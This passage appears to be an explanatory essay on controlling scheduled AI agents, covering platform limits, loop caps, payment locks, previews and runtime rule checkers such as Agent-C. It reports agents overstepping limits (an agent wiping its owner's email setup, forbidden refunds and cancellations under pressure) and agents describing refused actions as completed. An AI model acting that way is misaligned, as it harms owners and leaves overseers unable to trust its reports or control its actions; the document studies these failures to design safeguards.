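Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, not to measure how often. Their participants were looking for failures, and the agents had far more access than an office should grant. The failed schedules partly reflect bugs in an early version of OpenClaw. The endless conversation and the background scripts seem more relevant to standing orders, because they came from ordinary-sounding requests with no stated stopping point. But Ash and Flux both used Kimi K2.5, and an agent running on a different model might have asked when to stop.

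### What platforms provide

Claude Code can run a saved prompt on a schedule, when another program calls it, or when something happens in a code repository on GitHub. These cloud *scheduled tasks*, formerly called *routines*, are still a research preview. As Anthropic describes them, several of their limits prevent one fault and allow another:

- A schedule can't start a task more than once an hour. This slows down a runaway job but doesn't end it.
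- GitHub events have hourly caps, and Claude Code drops any events above them. The cap stops a flood, but each dropped event is a missed firing.
- Two GitHub events start two independent sessions, so their work can overlap.
- If the GitHub connection lapses, the task skips its runs until the owner reconnects. After 72 hours it turns itself off.

The history marks a run "Succeeded" if the session ended without a reported failure, even if Claude couldn't do the work, so the owner has to open the transcript to find out whether the work was done. Anthropic also specifies that a saved prompt can't count as approval for anything during the run, because it shows only that somebody stored it earlier. If the manager had saved "Pay the small invoices" as a weekly task, Claude would still need the manager's agreement before paying them on the 27th.

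Claude Code's local tasks run only while the desktop app is open and the computer is awake. If the computer is asleep for several scheduled runs, the app later starts one catch-up run for the most recent and discards the rest. Anthropic warns that a 9 AM task might run at 11 PM and suggests putting time limits in the prompt. If the manager schedules a payment run for 6 PM on the 24th but closes the laptop at 5 and doesn't open it until the next morning, the catch-up run starts on the 25th.

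Claude Code can also repeat a prompt within an open session. According to Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule*, such a task expires after seven days, which "bounds how long a forgotten loop can run". A limit like this would have ended Flux's job of checking for messages, but not the conversation, because each message triggered the next without a schedule.

Google Home helps mostly after a routine has run. Its Activity feed records when each routine ran and what started it. If a routine runs unexpectedly, Google advises users to check this history, compare it with the routine's starters and conditions, and test whether another routine triggers it. The participant in Cobb and colleagues' study who couldn't tell which applet had posted on Facebook needed a record like this. But the feed, as Google describes it, gives the cause of each run, so a user may still have to trace a longer chain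 of routines one step at a time.

Home Assistant's *Automation modes* lists four settings that let users choose what happens when a rule fires again while it is still running. The last column shows how each setting would handle a second invoice that arrives a minute after the first, while the first payment run is still going.

| Mode | Second trigger | Effect on the invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Single (default) | Home Assistant ignores it and logs a warning | The second stays unpaid |
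| Restart | The first run stops and a new one starts | The first may stay unpaid, or leave the bank unrecorded |
| Queued | The new run waits for the first to finish | The agent pays both in turn |
| Parallel | The new run starts immediately | Together they may exceed a monthly limit |

Queued mode looks best for payments, but Home Assistant doesn't check the conditions again when a run reaches the front of the queue, according to frenck.dev's June 2026 guide, *Automation modes in Home Assistant*. A payment that passed the date check on the 24th could therefore leave the bank on the 25th. A run that waits with no time limit, for example for the manager's answer, can also block the queue forever.

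The mode applies to each automation separately. It stops two runs of the invoice order from overlapping, but it doesn't stop the invoice order from running at the same time as another payment order.

### Breaking the acknowledgement loop

One way to find the loop is to record which order caused each action and which message triggered it. After a few exchanges with a supplier's automatic system, a short program could spot the repetition in this record. But keeping the record doesn't stop the loop, and the program can miss the repetition if the supplier's system replies from a new address without quoting the agent's email, because each reply then looks unrelated to what the agent sent.

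A cap on repeats can stop a loop without identifying its cause. OpenClaw's *Bot loop protection* counts the messages two bots send each other and temporarily silences the pair if they exceed a limit. In one OpenClaw example, the limit is 20 events in 60 seconds and the pause lasts 60 seconds. This catches only fast loops; according to the documentation, "slower exchanges below the budget can continue".

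The nine-day conversation would probably have continued under those settings. It used about 60,000 tokens, so even at only ten tokens per message, the agents would have averaged less than one message every two minutes. For the acknowledgement order, the manager would do better to limit the total number of automatic replies, for instance to three per supplier until a person in the office has looked at the exchange. But a busy supplier's fourth genuine email would then get no acknowledgement.

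The other common checks do little here. A preview would show the manager one polite acknowledgement, which looks fine by itself. Giving the manager time to cancel each email has the same weakness, and a lock that allows only one email at a time doesn't help because the messages already come one after another.

### Guarding the payments

A lock is more useful for the invoice order. Before a run pays anything, it takes a lock on the payment account, and no other run can use the account until the first releases it. With the two $400 invoices:

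1. The first run takes the lock and reads that the supplier has received $1,500.
2. It pays $400, records the new total of $1,900, and releases the lock.
3. The second run takes the lock, reads $1,900, and stops because another $400 would exceed the limit.

The lock has to cover reading the total as well as paying. If both runs read $1,500 first and then took turns to pay, the supplier would still get $2,300. The lock also doesn't determine which order takes priority. If the agent pays a $300 invoice on the 27th without approval, it breaks the month-end order even if it holds the lock.

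A crash during a payment is harder to handle, because trying again may pay twice and giving up may leave the invoice unpaid. According to Nous Research's *Cron Internals*, Hermes runs each scheduled occurrence of a recurring job at most once, which risks a missed run rather than a duplicate. OpenClaw gives each run an identifier. If a retry uses the same identifier while the first run is still active, OpenClaw reports that run as in progress and doesn't start another. An office could similarly check the supplier's invoice number and refuse to pay the same one twice, but this would miss a bill that the supplier sends again under a new number.

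A preview shows the manager a payment before the agent sends it, ideally with the orders that apply: "Pay $300 to the printer under the invoice order. It's the 27th, so I need your approval." If the agent shows previews only when it thinks approval is necessary, it will skip this one whenever it overlooks the month-end order, but if it previews every payment, the manager may stop reading the previews. The facts can also change after the manager agrees, so each approval should cover only one invoice and one amount.

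The preview also has to reach the right person. In one *Agents of Chaos* case, a researcher asked Ash, an agent owned by someone else, to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it suggested resetting the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" option. After the researcher confirmed twice at Ash's request, Ash wiped the email setup on its own machine. The owner had to reinstall it by hand, and the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

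The agent could prepare a payment and hold it for an hour before sending it, so that the manager has a chance to cancel. The telephone engineers' feature managers could similarly hold a message before anyone received it. But an hour won't help if the manager is asleep. The hold can also run past midnight on the 24th, so the agent should check the date and the other conditions again when the hold ends.

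### Show the facts, warn once or refuse?

A program that checks an action just before it happens can inform the agent, warn it or stop it. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, compared these choices in an airline's simulated customer service. The booking tools did not enforce the airline's own cancellation rules. A Qwen model with 235 billion parameters translated the written policy into 16 rules, and a program applied them in one of four ways:

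- **No check.** The agent had only the written policy, which it also had in the other three versions.
- **Facts shown.** When the agent looked up or changed a booking, the program added the relevant facts, such as the fare class, and stated which changes the rules already forbade.
- **One warning.** The program blocked a forbidden change and gave the reason, but allowed it if the agent sent exactly the same request again.
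- **Refusal.** The program blocked a forbidden change every time.

| Model | Check | Changes that broke a rule | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | None | 26 | 39% |
| Qwen3-235B | Facts shown | 4 | 52% |
| Qwen3-235B | One warning | 8 | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | Refusal | 0 | 54% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | None | 7 | 73.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Refusal | 0 | 75.5% |

Each row covers 100 runs for the larger model and 200 for the smaller one, which the researchers tested only without a check and with refusal. Every check helped the larger model, but the scores of 49% to 54% are too close to rank the checks. The smaller model's gain is within the margin of error. It rarely tried to break a rule, and most of its wrong changes used the wrong flight, payment method or passenger details, which these rules couldn't catch.

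The program counted violations of the same rules it enforced, so the zeros are less impressive than they look. With refusal, the larger model still made at least one wrong change in 35% of runs, down from 54%.

The single warning failed mostly when a simulated customer applied pressure. The program gave 30 warnings. The agent repeated nine of the forbidden requests, and eight of those went through and still broke a rule. In one run, the customer said a colleague had promised a cancellation, and the agent went ahead "as a goodwill gesture". A supplier who insists the manager has already agreed to a payment might have the same effect.

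Refusing an agent's actions can block correct work if the rules are wrong. The researchers had compared their rules with the benchmark's correct solutions and adjusted two rules before the experiment, after which the rules blocked none of 49 correct changes. When the model translated the policy again without those adjustments, the new rules blocked 10 of the 49. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a similar fault in another set of airline rules, which refused some cabin upgrades on basic-economy tickets that the policy allowed. A reference set of rules agreed with all 228 of the airline refusals it checked, so the two sets probably shared the misreading. An office could test whether a new payment rule blocks correct payments by running it on last year's, as long as somebody knows which of those were correct.

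Zhang and colleagues also tested whether agents repeat finished work. In a simulated purchasing project with ten steps, the agent had to perform each requested step once, unless the user explicitly ordered it again. Without reasoning, the larger Qwen model got the whole project right in 38% of runs from the conversation alone and in 55% with an accurate checklist. Telling it at each turn whether the step was due raised this to 84%, and refusing wrong actions raised it to 98%. In one run, the checklist marked a step as done, but the agent performed it again when the user mentioned it. An agent could similarly pay an invoice twice after a supplier's reminder, even if its context showed the invoice as paid. With reasoning, the gap between the checklist and refusal was smaller, at 80% and 95%.

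When the program refuses an action, the agent can also mislead the person by writing as if the action had been completed. In tests with the smaller model, the agent learned of a refusal only at the next turn, and it wrote about 70 of 86 refused actions as if it had completed them. When it was told in the same turn, it did this for 0 of 89. An office system with the same delay could tell the manager that an invoice was paid when the program had blocked the payment.

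Refusing actions did harm when the program had to rely on a model's judgment. On PM-Bench, the simulated week of reminders and errands, one version of the program refused any action unless the model had judged that its trigger had occurred. With the smaller Qwen model, it refused about 22 actions a week, 17 of which were due, and the average score fell from 0.63 to 0.55. So refusal suits the month-end order, where the date and the manager's approval are on record, much better than it suits an order that depends on judging whether a photo shows an invoice. A program that can only refuse actions also can't make the agent pay an invoice it has overlooked.

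### Rules about the order of actions

Whether a payment is allowed may depend on what the agent did earlier. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a system called Agent-C to enforce such rules. One of their test cases is a shop assistant that must identify a customer before opening an order. Agent-C works roughly like this:

1. It keeps a record of every tool the agent has used, with the inputs and results.
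2. When the model proposes a new action, a solver checks whether adding it to the record would break a rule.
3. If it would, Agent-C blocks the action, tells the model why, and has it try again until it proposes a permitted action or runs out of attempts.

Agent-C can step in while an open model is still writing the request. It has to wait for the complete request from commercial models, because their makers don't give outsiders the necessary access.

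The shop's rule doesn't just require that the assistant has identified somebody. The lookup must have succeeded, and the customer it found must own the order. Otherwise, identifying one customer would open everyone's orders. A rule for the month-end order needs similar detail:

> Before the agent pays an invoice on or after the 25th, it must have asked the manager about that invoice and that amount, and the manager must have said yes.

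If the rule required only that the manager had approved a payment, one approval would release every invoice until the end of the month.

In retail and airline tests, Agent-C raised the share of runs that followed the rules from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed within the rules rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to refund a credit card purchase to the customer's PayPal account, which its instructions forbade.

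The 100% means the agents followed the rules as Kamath and colleagues formalised them, so it doesn't cover mistakes in the rules themselves. The check also applies only to the tools connected to it. If the agent can email the bookkeeper and ask for the invoice to go out today, a rule about the payment tool won't stop it.
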